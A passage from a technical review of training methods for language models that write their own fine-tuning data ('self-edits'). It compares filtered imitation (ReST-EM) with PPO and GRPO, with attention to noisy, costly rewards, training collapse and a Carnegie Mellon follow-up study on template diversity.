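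To keep following the policy gradient, later steps would have to weight each self-edit by how much more or less probable it has become since sampling. For long texts, that weight soon becomes extreme. If training makes each of 300 tokens 1% more probable, the whole self-edit becomes about 20 times as probable. SFT gives each kept self-edit the same weight throughout, so over many steps it fits the generator to the distribution of winners instead of following the policy gradient. For the passages, that distribution is proportional to $F(e)^4\, p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(e \mid C)$. With 50 examples per round, the generator can approximate it only loosely, and too many steps would make the generator memorize the examples.

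This also explains why ReST-EM can make a large change from little data without a clip. The kept self-edits are a fixed target, so once the generator imitates them well, training on them no longer changes it much. But while Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model each round, the published procedure of Zweiger and colleagues updates the current weights, so any harm from one round would carry over into the next. Two rounds are too few to show whether such harm builds up.

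The derivation doesn't explain why PPO and GRPO failed, either. It shows that filtering's first step is the same as that of a basic policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward. If that step helps, the trouble with PPO and GRPO must come from what they do differently, such as lowering the probability of self-edits with below-average scores, or from unreported settings.

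## What sparse, noisy and costly rewards do to each method

Zweiger and colleagues report that PPO and GRPO were unstable on self-edits, but they don't say why. Scores from an inner loop are often tied, partly random, compute-intensive and soon out of date. Any of these problems could disrupt a policy gradient, but most also harm filtering, so they explain the SEAL results only if they harm PPO and GRPO more. The evidence below comes from models trained on rewards that take less compute, such as program tests, so each explanation is only a possibility.

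### Groups in which every self-edit scores the same

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. As *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes, the gradient is zero when the rewards are identical, whether the outputs all failed or all succeeded. Filtered behavior cloning with a pass-or-fail reward also has nothing to train on when every self-edit fails, but it trains on all of them when they all succeed. SEAL's filter keeps the best of five self-edits for each passage, so there is always one to train on, even if all five tied and the choice was arbitrary.

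SEAL's puzzle generator began with a success rate of 20%. If its attempts were independent, a group of five would contain no success 33% of the time, and a group of 15, the number SEAL used, 3.5% of the time. The true shares are probably higher, because attempts at the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together. Groups with no success would provide no training signal under either GRPO or the pass-or-fail filter. Later in training, at SEAL's final success rate of 72.5%, about 20% of groups of five would contain only successes, again assuming independence. These groups would also provide no signal under GRPO. The filter would keep all five self-edits for imitation, but this would help little, because training a generator on an unselected sample of its own outputs does not move it in any particular direction on average.

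*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the advantages that result when a trainer adds artificial failures to a group of successes. With one failure added to eight successes, each success gets an advantage of 0.33 and the failure gets −2.67. An artificial self-edit with a reward of zero would need no inner loop, so adding one would take almost no extra compute. However, the paper warns that larger advantages don't lead to better performance.

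Zero gradients waste compute without making training unstable, but groups with a single success might destabilize it. When one of $G$ outputs succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ and each failure's is $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. These values are 2 and −0.5 for five outputs, and 3.7 and −0.27 for 15. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, cut off long answers, which made successes rare. It attributes noisy gradients and unstable training to the large advantages in such groups, so it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's.

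Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives lopsided groups the same weight as evenly split ones. The squared advantages in a group always add up to $G$, so a group of eight that splits 7–1 has the same total as one that splits 4–4. Without the division, the 7–1 group would have 44% of the other's total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the division as making nearly unanimous groups "louder", which is true only in comparison with their weight without it. The added weight does harm if the odd one out was a fluke.

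### A lead of one answer

Flukes are likely when the reward is a test score. Suppose four copies trained on the bridge passage answer 6 of the 15 questions correctly and the fifth answers 7. Because of that one extra correct answer, GRPO gives the fifth self-edit an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that recommend products or content, proves that when one reward in a group is a single step above the rest, the advantages are the same as for one full success among failures, because the size of the step cancels out. If the differences between rewards are no larger than the measurement error, chance determines which outputs get positive advantages.

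SEAL's scores are coarse and noisy. Each passage comes with about five questions, so an average over three runs can take only about 16 values. Fine-tuning the same model on the same self-edit can give different results, and averaging over runs reduces that variation. The score also depends on the choice of questions, because a self-edit that happens to mention the right date scores well if one of the questions is about that date. Using more questions would reduce this second source of noise, but adding runs would not.

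Amplified noise has stopped at least one model from learning. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a language model to expand search queries and documents, using estimated rewards that varied randomly by only about 0.00001. When all the outputs in a group should have received the same reward, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation made this variation as large as a real difference in reward. Normalizing across the batch also worked poorly, because all the outputs for one input then tended to get advantages of the same sign. Subtracting the group mean without dividing solved the problem.

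*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found a similar effect in agents that earned a small bonus at each step for predicting their next observation. When the bonus supplied most of the variation within a group, normalization cancelled the coefficient meant to keep it small. The paper measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, and its agents collapsed. It normalized over as many as 200 steps at once. In a group of five self-edits, no advantage can exceed 2, so one fluke does less damage.

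*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error. For a prompt with $K$ outputs, the expected squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is at least

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{RV}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\|^2\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to noise and RV is the variance of the rewards for that prompt. If the noise stays the same while the generator's outputs become more alike in quality, RV shrinks and the bound rises. Doubling the number of outputs halves it.

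*Noise-corrected GRPO* argues that dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards puts prompts on a common scale, which lowers the variance of the gradient and steadies training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when rewards were fine-grained and noisy, and made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards. SEAL's passage scores are noisy and close together, so GRPO without the division is an obvious variant to try on them. The SEAL paper doesn't say whether the team tried this.

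Noise also affects filtering. If five self-edits are equally good and their scores have normally distributed noise, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the self-edit's true quality. Best-of-five selection then keeps a random self-edit as if it were better than the others. It also discards the size of the winner's lead, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

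In a single step, filtering is noisier than GRPO. Suppose the scores are pure chance and the gradients for the five self-edits are uncorrelated and equally long. The filter follows the winner's gradient, while GRPO averages all five, weighted by their advantages, and the result is 45% as long as the winner's. Noise in each step therefore can't explain why SEAL found filtering steadier. The difference could arise over many steps, because the filter's 50 winners are a fixed target, whereas GRPO draws fresh noise at every update.

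SEAL reduced the noise by running each inner loop three times, but testing more self-edits might have been a better use of the compute. If the random variation in a single run is as large as the real differences between self-edits, picking the best of five by their average over three runs gives a self-edit whose true quality is about 1.0 standard deviation above the generator's average. Picking the best of 15 on one run each also takes 15 inner loops but raises that figure to 1.2. Testing more self-edits remains better until the noise variance is almost five times the real variance. The calculation assumes smooth scores, and ties on a five-question test would narrow the gap.

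### What a batch costs

In most reinforcement learning for language models, scoring an output takes little compute. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a reward based on human preferences typically takes one pass through a model, and that simple pattern matching can check a verifiable answer. Scoring a self-edit, however, takes a whole fine-tuning run and a test.

An illustrative GRPO run of 200 updates, each with 64 passages and eight self-edits per passage, would require 102,400 inner loops. At SEAL's measured speed of 750 inner loops in six hours, this would take about 820 hours, or 34 days, compared with 12 hours for SEAL's two rounds of filtering. Averaging over three runs per self-edit, as SEAL did, would triple the time. Inner loops don't depend on one another, so using more GPUs would shorten the run but not lower its cost.

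The comparison favors filtering in one respect, because the GRPO run would score about 205 times as many self-edits (102,400 against 500) and might learn much more from them. But if GRPO were limited to SEAL's 1,500 inner loops, it could make fewer than three updates of this size. To make 200 updates, it could use only seven or eight inner loops for each, which is a single passage per update.

Small batches make the gradient noisier. If each passage contributes an independent estimate with variance $v$, the average over $N$ passages has variance $v/N$, so going from 64 passages to one multiplies the typical error by eight. With one passage, the update also reinforces whatever suited that passage along with what makes a self-edit good in general. For example, if mentioning ferries helped with the bridge questions, the update pushes the model towards mentioning ferries, and only averaging over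 other passages would cancel that push.

A lower learning rate can compensate, since 64 small steps, each on one passage, average out to roughly one larger step on 64 passages. The trainer has to lower it deliberately because Adam, the usual optimizer, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a gradient that is mostly noise still moves the weights by close to the full amount. Clipping doesn't help on the first update after sampling.

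Small groups cause a related problem because GRPO estimates its baseline from the group. With two outputs, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores are close or far apart, unless the scores tie.

Some evidence suggests that larger batches help. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on computer-generated questions about fictional people, on arithmetic stories and on logic puzzles. While developing the method on small models, they noticed that more outputs per question and larger batches made training more stable and improved the results. They settled on 16 outputs per question for models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Memory limited them to eight for 4-billion-parameter models and four for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is from the same family as SEAL's model. They suggest that using fewer outputs may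 have contributed to the mixed results on larger models.

This was observed during development, without a controlled comparison, and the larger models also started stronger and had less room to improve. Still, GRPO doesn't always need 512 outputs per update, since the small models used 32, with eight on each of four GPUs. Each run covered 10,000 questions, so a small model wrote 160,000 outputs, and a run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 100 GPU-hours. Scoring 160,000 self-edits at SEAL's speed would take about 2,560 GPU-hours.

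### Scores that go out of date

Each score takes a lot of compute to obtain, so a trainer may want to use it more than once. PPO's ratio $\rho$ corrects for the change in the text's probability, but for self-edits the reward also changes as the weights are updated. A later step on the same batch needs $r(e,\tau,\theta_{\text{new}})$, the score that the self-edit would earn if applied to the current weights. The trainer has only $r(e,\tau,\theta_{\text{old}})$, and no ratio of probabilities can convert one into the other. Zweiger and colleagues represent the reward's dependence on the weights by including them in the state of the reinforcement learning problem, although the generator observes only the passage.

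Training the generator to write a list that says when the Ansel Bridge opened may also teach it the date. That list would then get a lower reward on the updated model, while a list about the toll, which scored lower before, might now be more useful. The stored scores would still rank the list with the date higher.

PPO's first step on a batch uses current scores, but every later step uses scores earned by an earlier version of the generator. Clipping keeps the generator fairly close to that version, which probably limits the error this causes. The value function is also out of date, because it learns to predict reward from scores measured on earlier weights. GRPO with one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, avoids outdated scores but requires a full set of inner loops for every update.

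ReST-EM is at least as exposed to stale scores within a round. SEAL's generator takes ten steps on the 50 winners without a probability ratio or clipping, so by the last step the scores come from a model nine steps back. The next round samples and scores new self-edits. Both methods depend mostly on how self-edits compare with one another, so stale scores would mislead them if the ranking had changed, but not if all the scores had fallen equally. Staleness would favor filtering only if SEAL's PPO runs made many passes over each batch, and the paper doesn't report how many.

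The SEAL paper doesn't measure how quickly scores change either. Applying one round's 250 self-edits to the updated model and comparing the old and new scores would take only 250 inner loops, or about two hours. A trainer could avoid the problem by having the generator write for a separate student model that always starts from the same weights, because then a self-edit's expected score never changes.

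### Penalties on long texts

Filtering only raises the probability of the texts it keeps. GRPO also lowers probabilities, which affects the model differently from raising them. It gives a negative advantage to every output that scores below its group's average, however good the generator has become.

A language model computes a score $z_k$ for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the training text contains token $y$, the gradient of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to $z_y$ and $-p_k$ with respect to every other $z_k$. A positive advantage therefore raises $z_y$ in steps that shrink toward zero as $p_y$ approaches one, while a negative advantage lowers $z_y$ in steps that grow toward their maximum size as $p_y$ approaches zero. A negative advantage also raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or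 not those tokens are better.

A long output makes this worse because every token shares the same advantage. If a list about the Ansel Bridge fails because of one false line, the update also lowers the probability of its spelling, grammar and line breaks. Successful lists share these features, so the effects on them cancel on average over many samples, but only roughly with five or eight. Mistakenly raising a text's probability moves the generator towards something it could already write, whereas lowering it by mistake doesn't determine which texts become more likely instead, and most strings of tokens are gibberish.

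PPO's clip only partly limits this. It applies to each token separately, so if all 300 tokens of a self-edit fall to 0.8 times their old probability, the whole text becomes about $10^{29}$ times less likely. When the advantage is negative, the clip also has no effect if the ratio of new to old probability is above 1. If updates for other texts have made a penalized token ten times as probable, the gradient that pushes it back down is ten times as strong.

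*What Broke & Why* notes that averaging the loss within each output reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. A failed list of forty implications would be penalized less per token than a failed list of four, which could push the generator towards longer outputs. Removing the averaging fixes this bias but makes long failures the largest negative contributions to the batch's update.

This explanation fits SEAL's results, since PPO and GRPO use negative advantages and filtering does not. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also supports it, and warns that unlimited negative updates can make a model collapse. But negative examples also show a model what to avoid, and the method that used them did better in the most detailed recent study of collapse.

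### A model that improves and then collapses

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write Python programs for competition problems. The reward was binary and depended on whether a program passed its tests. Unlike with a post-update reward, no inner loop changed any weights before the test, so the scores were not compute-heavy, outdated, or affected by randomness from inner-loop fine-tuning.

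In one run of 200 updates with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates and then fell almost to zero. Lin then compared REINFORCE with GRPO in chains of ten training campaigns, drawing 16 programs per problem with both. Each campaign lasted 20 updates and normally started where the last one ended. He also tried two ways of managing a chain. Early stopping carried forward the best checkpoint from each campaign and set the next campaign's length based on when that checkpoint occurred. CARE, a set of rules applied after each campaign, could go back to an earlier checkpoint or shorten the next campaign.

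The table gives the percentage of programs that passed at the end of the chain, averaged over seeds, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9 (2.1–9.5), 5 seeds | 11.8 (5.2–18.3), 5 seeds |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5 (6.3–12.7), 5 seeds | 13.8 (2.8–27.3), 5 seeds |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2, 5 seeds | 22.2 (14.1–28.0), 3 seeds |
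| GRPO | 6.8, 4 or 5 seeds | 20.7 (15.7–25.1), 5 seeds |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7, 4 or 5 seeds | 20.4 (10.9–28.6), 5 seeds |
| GRPO with early stopping | not run | 17.0 (0.0–28.1), 3 seeds |

One GRPO chain on the 3B model failed in its last campaign, and the paper is inconsistent about which of the two conditions lost a seed.

GRPO beat REINFORCE by nine points on the 7B model, which is probably a real difference, although the intervals overlap slightly. The two were close on the 3B model. Neither method improved the 7B model, since Lin gives 25.0% for the untrained model on held-out problems, above every average in the table. A penalty for drifting from a reference model didn't prevent collapse. In a separate test with three campaigns of 50 updates, REINFORCE ended the last one at 22% without the penalty, 8% with a constant penalty and 0% with a rising one.

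Lin concludes that GRPO improves on REINFORCE but does not prevent collapse. Within a campaign, the 7B model's pass rate fell from its peak by an average of 17.6 points under REINFORCE and 16.5 under GRPO. GRPO did better because it kept more of its progress from one campaign to the next. Even with early stopping, one of the three GRPO chains fell from 64.8% in its seventh campaign to zero at the end of its tenth.

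The figures within campaigns are weaker evidence than they look. Each reading comes from 16 programs for one randomly chosen problem, so a hard problem can look like a collapse. The peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy readings, so it overstates the model's performance, just as picking the best of five overstates a self-edit's quality. Some of the 17-point fall would therefore appear even if the model never changed. The scores at the end of the chains aren't selected this way, and they are low enough to show that training did harm.

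The method Lin calls GRPO differs from his REINFORCE in two settings. It subtracts the group's average reward, and it has the sampling software supply extra token data. Lin calls the subtraction normalization but does not describe dividing by the standard deviation, so the experiment mainly tests a baseline and provides little evidence about groups with nearly tied rewards.

If a failed program earns zero, as is usual with a binary reward, REINFORCE without a baseline has no negative advantages. Its update then matches one step of SFT on the programs that passed, so Lin's REINFORCE runs amount to filtering with fresh samples at every step. These runs still collapsed, so filtering doesn't guarantee stability. Adding a baseline, which penalizes failures, raised the 7B model's final score. At least with 16 samples per problem and exact rewards, then, collapse can happen without negative advantages,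 and negative advantages aren't always harmful.

SEAL's filtering may have looked stable partly because it was short. Its two rounds came to 20 optimizer steps, and Lin's 200-update run was still improving at step 20. The step counts are not directly comparable, because SEAL trained LoRA matrices with a learning rate 300 times as high, but a GRPO run that peaked early and then collapsed would look unstable next to a method that stopped after two rounds. A fair comparison would test checkpoints throughout both runs and keep the best from each. This is slow for self-edits, because testing one checkpoint on SEAL's 200 evaluation passages takes 200 inner loops, or about 1.6 hours. Checking a 200-update run every ten updates would add 32 hours.

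## The Carnegie Mellon study: repeated filtering when the model writes its own templates

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a January 2026 paper by Alistair Cheong and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, repeats SEAL's passage experiment with a newer model. It reports four rounds of filtering, while SEAL's passage results cover only two. In two of the paper's conditions, the model writes its own instructions for making training data and chooses its own training settings. Those instructions soon became nearly identical. With SEAL's best human-written prompt instead, accuracy fell in every round.

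### Four ways to write a self-edit

In SEAL's passage experiment, people wrote the prompt and chose the fine-tuning settings, and the model supplied only the content. Cheong and colleagues had the model first write a template, without seeing any passage. A template contains six settings, including the learning rate and the number of epochs, and an instruction, such as to paraphrase each sentence and then turn it into a question. The model then applies the instruction to a passage. The resulting texts and the settings make up a self-edit.

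The study has four conditions:

- **"Implications"** uses SEAL's standard prompt and SEAL's settings.
- **"Rewrite"** uses the SEAL prompt that asks for the passage in a few different wordings, with the same settings.
- **No archive** has the model write templates. Nothing carries over between rounds except through its weights.
- **With archive** also has the model write templates, but first shows it the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores.

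All four conditions start from Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that reasons before answering, because earlier Qwen models often failed to write usable templates. In each iteration of the last two, the model writes five templates and applies each one three times to each of 50 SQuAD passages, for a total of 750 self-edits. With the fixed prompts, it writes 15 self-edits per passage, which also totals 750.

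The filter resembles SEAL's but keeps two self-edits per passage instead of one, which the researchers hoped would preserve more variety. With a fixed prompt, the filter keeps the two best self-edits. When the model writes its own templates, the filter considers only templates that raised accuracy on the passage, picks the two with the highest average accuracy, and keeps the best self-edit from each. Fine-tuning then trains the model both to write the selected templates and to apply them.

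### Accuracy over four rounds

The researchers tested the model before training (iteration 0) and after each round on SEAL's 200 validation passages, with one self-edit per passage. The table gives the percentage of questions that the updated copies answered correctly. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points, except for the 4.4% result, which has an interval of ±1.4 points.

| Iteration | "Implications" | "Rewrite" | No archive | With archive |
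|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The "Implications" prompt gained 7.1 points over four rounds, about as much as it gained over two rounds in SEAL. The "Rewrite" prompt lost 9.6 points, although it had gained about six in SEAL. Both changes are larger than the uncertainty given by the intervals. The score of the version without an archive barely changed.

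The intervals reflect only differences between passages. The paper reports one run per condition. In the last two conditions, all 200 passages used the same template, so one unlucky choice of settings could lower the whole score. The results tables also omit Qwen3-8B's accuracy without any self-edit, so readers can't tell whether a score of 28% means the updates helped.

### How a few templates take over

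Cheong and colleagues blame the filter for the loss of variety. If one template does slightly better than the rest, it fills much of the fine-tuning set, the model writes more templates like it, and the filter keeps those too.

This effect is strong because of how the study builds its training set. Each round yields up to 100 examples of template writing, two for each passage. The model writes templates before it sees a passage, so all the examples have the same prompt. They have at most five different answers between them, so fine-tuning shows the model the same few texts dozens of times.

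Suppose one of the five templates ranks first on every passage, so it supplies 50 of the 100 examples. If the model learns to write templates in those proportions, each template in the next round has a 50% chance of having the winning form, and there is an 81% chance that at least two of the five will have it. Two are enough to fill both places on every passage, which leaves no other form in the training set. If the filter had kept only one template per passage, as SEAL kept one self-edit, the winner would have supplied every example after the first round.

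A general result supports this account. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a model that repeatedly retrains on outputs selected from groups of $K$ candidates, with better outputs more likely to be selected. Each round changes the probability of an output $x$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, H_t(x), \qquad 0 < H_t(x) < K,$$

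where $H_t(x)$ is larger for outputs with higher rewards. Over many rounds these factors multiply, and the model ends up writing only outputs that earn the maximum reward. The guaranteed improvement in each round is proportional to the variance of the exponentiated reward, so a generator whose templates all score alike has little left to gain from filtering. The proof assumes that the model fits the selected data exactly and that rewards never change, neither of which holds for self-edits.

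Filtering doesn't always narrow a model in every sense. *Mind the Gap* (2024) repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5-7B on its own solutions to school math problems. When the solutions were filtered using reference answers, the model remained as likely as before to find a correct answer within a given number of attempts. When they were filtered by a larger but fallible model, it became less likely to do so, because it settled on wrong answers that had passed the filter. A self-edit's score depends on about five questions, so it is closer to the fallible model's judgments than to reference answers.

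### Measuring the loss of variety

To measure how alike the templates were, Cheong and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns each instruction $i$ into a vector $e_i$ of length one. The similarity score is the average over all ten pairs of templates in an iteration:

$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \frac{1+ e_i \cdot e_j}{2}.$$

Identical instructions score 1. Unrelated vectors, at right angles to each other, would score 0.5, so the scores look high even at the start.

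Without an archive, the templates' similarity rose from 0.79 before training to 0.93 after two rounds and then stayed at about 0.92. With an archive, it rose from 0.81 to 0.98. If variety is measured as the distance from 1, the templates lost about two thirds of it without an archive and 90% with one. The settings also converged, reaching a similarity of 0.98 without an archive and 1.00 with one, on a similar scale.

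Without an archive, the model settled on templates that used metaphors, if-then statements and paradoxes. A training text in this style about the Ansel Bridge might read, "The toll was a tide that went out when the loan was repaid." This explains why the toll ended but not when. The prompt for writing templates encouraged these formats by calling for unconventional ideas and discouraging standard ones such as summaries.

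The paper suggests that these formats preserve few of the facts needed to answer SQuAD's questions, which would explain the low accuracy. The training settings may explain it equally well. For a self-edit of 16 short texts, SEAL's settings give 160 weight updates, while the last validation template written without an archive gives ten, at about a third of the learning rate. The model copies trained with that template may have trained too little to learn the passage. All five of the first training templates had learning rates of half SEAL's or less, so the filter had no example of stronger training to select. The filter also keeps or rejects each template as a whole, so it discards a good instruction that comes with poor settings.

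The model wrote five templates per iteration, only 25 over the whole run, including those written before training. The search was therefore narrower than one might expect from 750 self-edits per iteration.

### What the archive contributed

The 4.4% at iteration 0 came from the untrained model, so filtering did not cause it. The template set a learning rate 50% above SEAL's and trained for 15 epochs, which severely damaged the copies. Two of the five training templates in that iteration had learning rates five times SEAL's. They entered the archive as the worst examples, and in the next iteration the model wrote templates with lower rates. Cheong and colleagues credit the archive with this recovery, but the model had also just gone through a round of filtering and fine-tuning that favored the other templates. The two effects can't be separated because no run used the archive without fine-tuning.

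The archive also gave the model the results of SEAL's human tuning. The researchers seeded the archive with SEAL's "Rewrite" and long-list prompts and SEAL's settings, and told the model to stay close to the settings of the best entries. Most templates soon combined the two seed prompts, asking for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications. The version with an archive may therefore have outperformed the version without one mostly because it had better starting material.

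The two seed templates ranked first and second throughout, partly because their scores came from easier conditions. The archive listed both at about 49%, which Zweiger and colleagues had measured with a different model, a different grader and the original passage included in the training data. "Implications" scored about 20 points lower in the Carnegie Mellon setup than in SEAL, so the long-list prompt would probably have scored lower too. After iteration 0, no new template scored high or low enough to enter the four shown to the model, so those four stayed the same.

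The later drop from 45.1% to 36.5% is weak evidence that lost variety lowers accuracy. The validation templates at iterations 2 and 4 contain the same instruction, word for word. They differ only in that the template at iteration 2 averages gradients over two texts before each weight update, while the one at iteration 4 updates after every text. The drop must come from that setting, from changes in the model's weights or from chance. Accuracy on the 50 training passages, averaged over five templates, was steadier, at 38.0% after one round, 40.1% after two and 36.3% after four.

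### Why "Rewrite" got worse

The drop in accuracy with the "Rewrite" template is the study's strongest evidence that repeated filtering does harm. The template never changed, so a loss of template variety can't explain the drop. Ordinary overfitting to the training passages can't explain it either, because accuracy on those 50 passages also fell, from 49.6% to 43.3%.

Cheong and colleagues suggest that the filter came to favor shorter, safer rewrites. A long rewrite covers more facts, but each paraphrase is another chance to distort one. If the filter rejects long rewrites because of these distortions, the model learns to be brief and eventually leaves out facts needed to answer the questions. A list of implications can grow by adding new statements, with less risk of distorting the old ones.

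The average lengths partly fit this hypothesis. Rewrites of the validation passages shrank from 2,478 characters to 1,827 over four rounds, while lists of implications grew from 2,263 to 3,200. But three quarters or more of the shrinkage came in the first round, when accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by another 6.2 points over the next three rounds, although the rewrites became only 7% shorter, so something besides length must have contributed.

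The hypothesis also has to explain why training on winners would lower the average score. Choosing the top two of 15 rewrites may favor the kind whose scores vary more, even if its average is lower. Suppose that a careful rewrite always teaches three of five answers, while a short one teaches all five a fifth of the time and two otherwise. The short kind averages 2.6, but it beats the careful kind whenever it happens to contain the right facts. The generator can learn to write short rewrites from these examples but can't learn to predict the questions, so its average score would fall. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied with length, which would test this idea.

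Alternatively, the rewrites may have remained good while the model became worse at learning from them, since the same model writes and learns. The fine-tuning targets were finished texts, which may have taught a reasoning model to skip its reasoning. Training copies of the original Qwen3-8B on the final generator's rewrites would show whether the problem was in the texts or the weights.

### Differences from SEAL

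The paper lists five differences from SEAL that might explain why "Rewrite" fell in one study and rose in the other.

The researchers left the original passage out of the training data so that any improvement would come from the model's own texts. Other work has kept it, including the SEAL setup in *Agentic-TTT* (2026). Cheong and colleagues suggest that the passage may have stabilized SEAL's model against drift. Ferbach and colleagues show in theory that mixing reference data into every round keeps a retrained model within a bounded distance of that data. But SEAL adds the passage only in the inner loop, so it can't directly limit drift in the generator's weights. The passage could hide some of the damage, since a copy might learn a date from it that the rewrite omits. It also changes which self-edits are selected.

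Unlike SEAL's base model, this model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning it on a small set of its own outputs could undo some of that training. The researchers also reused settings that the SEAL team had tuned for Qwen2.5-7B, including a high learning rate for the outer loop. Either the earlier training or the reused settings could have caused the steady decline with "Rewrite", but both also applied to "Implications", which improved.

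Keeping two self-edits instead of one doubled the number of training examples per round from 50 to 100. With SEAL's batch size and number of epochs, it would also double the number of training steps. Selection was also stricter if the scores rank self-edits correctly, because the top two of 15 are on average at the 91st percentile of the generator's self-edits, compared with the 83rd for SEAL's best of five.

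The last difference is that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader, with a shorter grading prompt. This change could raise or lower every score in the study, but it is unlikely to explain a decline within one condition, because the same grader marked every iteration.

### The missing policy-gradient run

Cheong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would shift probability softly towards better templates, while ReST-EM forces the model to imitate a very small set of winning templates. They leave this to future work and suggest that a reasoning model might avoid the instability seen in SEAL. Since they ran neither GRPO nor PPO, the study can't show that a policy gradient would have kept more variety or prevented the decline.

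Theory only partly supports their expectation. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) predict that STaR's filtering concentrates on one of several equally correct solutions, because the solution that starts out more probable gains probability faster. GRPO would leave their relative probabilities unchanged on average, but it has no mechanism to restore a solution that became rare through random sampling. This contrast depends on how one models the update, because equally good outputs also keep their relative probabilities under filtering in the expectation-maximization account and in the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues.

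Templates differ in score, so GRPO would also keep reinforcing one that beat the others round after round. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's answers even on questions it had not solved. Policy gradients don't guarantee steady accuracy either. Lin saw both REINFORCE and GRPO collapse on programming problems.

GRPO might still have helped with "Rewrite". It responds to average reward, so in the example above it would on balance favor the careful rewrites over the short, variable ones. Its scores would also be unusually reliable for template writing, because each template's score is averaged over 150 self-edits. However, a single comparison of five templates would require 750 inner loops.

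### Keeping templates varied

The paper mainly proposes adding explicit pressure for novelty. An archive could use MAP-Elites, a search method that sorts solutions into categories and keeps the best in each, even if it scores lower than the best in other categories. The archive would then keep a good question-and-answer template alongside a good paraphrasing one. To address the decline in accuracy, Cheong and colleagues suggest adding the original passage or other outside text to the training data, changing the reward to discourage compression, or searching more widely.

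The selection step could also reward novelty, as methods for other tasks do. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) scores answers that agree with the majority above those that don't, then uses embeddings to give more credit to unusual answers within each group, so novelty can't outweigh agreement. A self-edit trainer could similarly favor unusual templates among those that improve accuracy, using the embeddings that the Carnegie Mellon study already computed.

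*DIVE* (2025) samples more answers per question, pools them with those from all earlier rounds and selects a varied set. This raised diversity measures on mathematics problems by 10 to 45% without lowering quality. Pooling old self-edits would need no new inner loops, but their scores might be out of date.

Another approach is to select outputs using more than one reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), models retrained on outputs chosen by a mixture of rewards stayed more varied than those retrained on outputs chosen by a single reward. For self-edits, a second reward could measure how many of the passage's facts the texts cover.

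A simpler way to address the repetition in the template data would be to include each successful template only once per round, however many passages it won. Better templates would then no longer crowd out the others, though the model would learn less about which successful templates worked best.

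## What filtering discards, measured where both methods were run

The MIT team published no scores for its PPO and GRPO runs, and the Carnegie Mellon team ran neither method. A limited literature search in October 2026 found no other paper that compares filtering with a policy gradient on self-edits, though one may exist. Several papers compare the two on mathematics, counting and symbol puzzles, where a program can check each answer with very little computation.

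### What the filter drops

A filter turns a batch of scored self-edits into a set of texts to imitate. Four kinds of information can disappear on the way:

- Failed self-edits. A list about the Ansel Bridge that dates the end of the toll to 1985 teaches the copy a wrong answer. The filter deletes the list, so nothing in training marks that date as a mistake.
- The size of an improvement. One list raises the score from 5 correct answers to 6, and another raises it from 5 to 12. A filter that keeps every improvement gives them equal weight.
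- The ranking among kept self-edits. The Carnegie Mellon filter keeps the two best for each passage and trains on both in the same way, so the generator can't learn which was better.
- Prompts on which nothing passed. If none of the five lists about a passage on tax law raises the score, a filter for improvements drops the passage. The training set then contains no trace of the failure.

The filtering rule also determines how much each prompt counts. Suppose the generator writes 20 self-edits for an easy passage, of which 18 succeed, and 20 for a hard one, of which 2 succeed. Keeping every success gives the easy passage nine times as many training examples. Keeping one success per passage, as SEAL did (though not for puzzles), gives the two passages equal weight but discards 17 of the 18 successes on the easy one. Under GRPO, the advantages of the successful self-edits add up to 6 for either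 passage, compared with 10 for a passage on which half succeeded.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) filtered answers to counting problems, keeping every correct one. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, about 7%.

### Filtering almost matched GRPO in 2025

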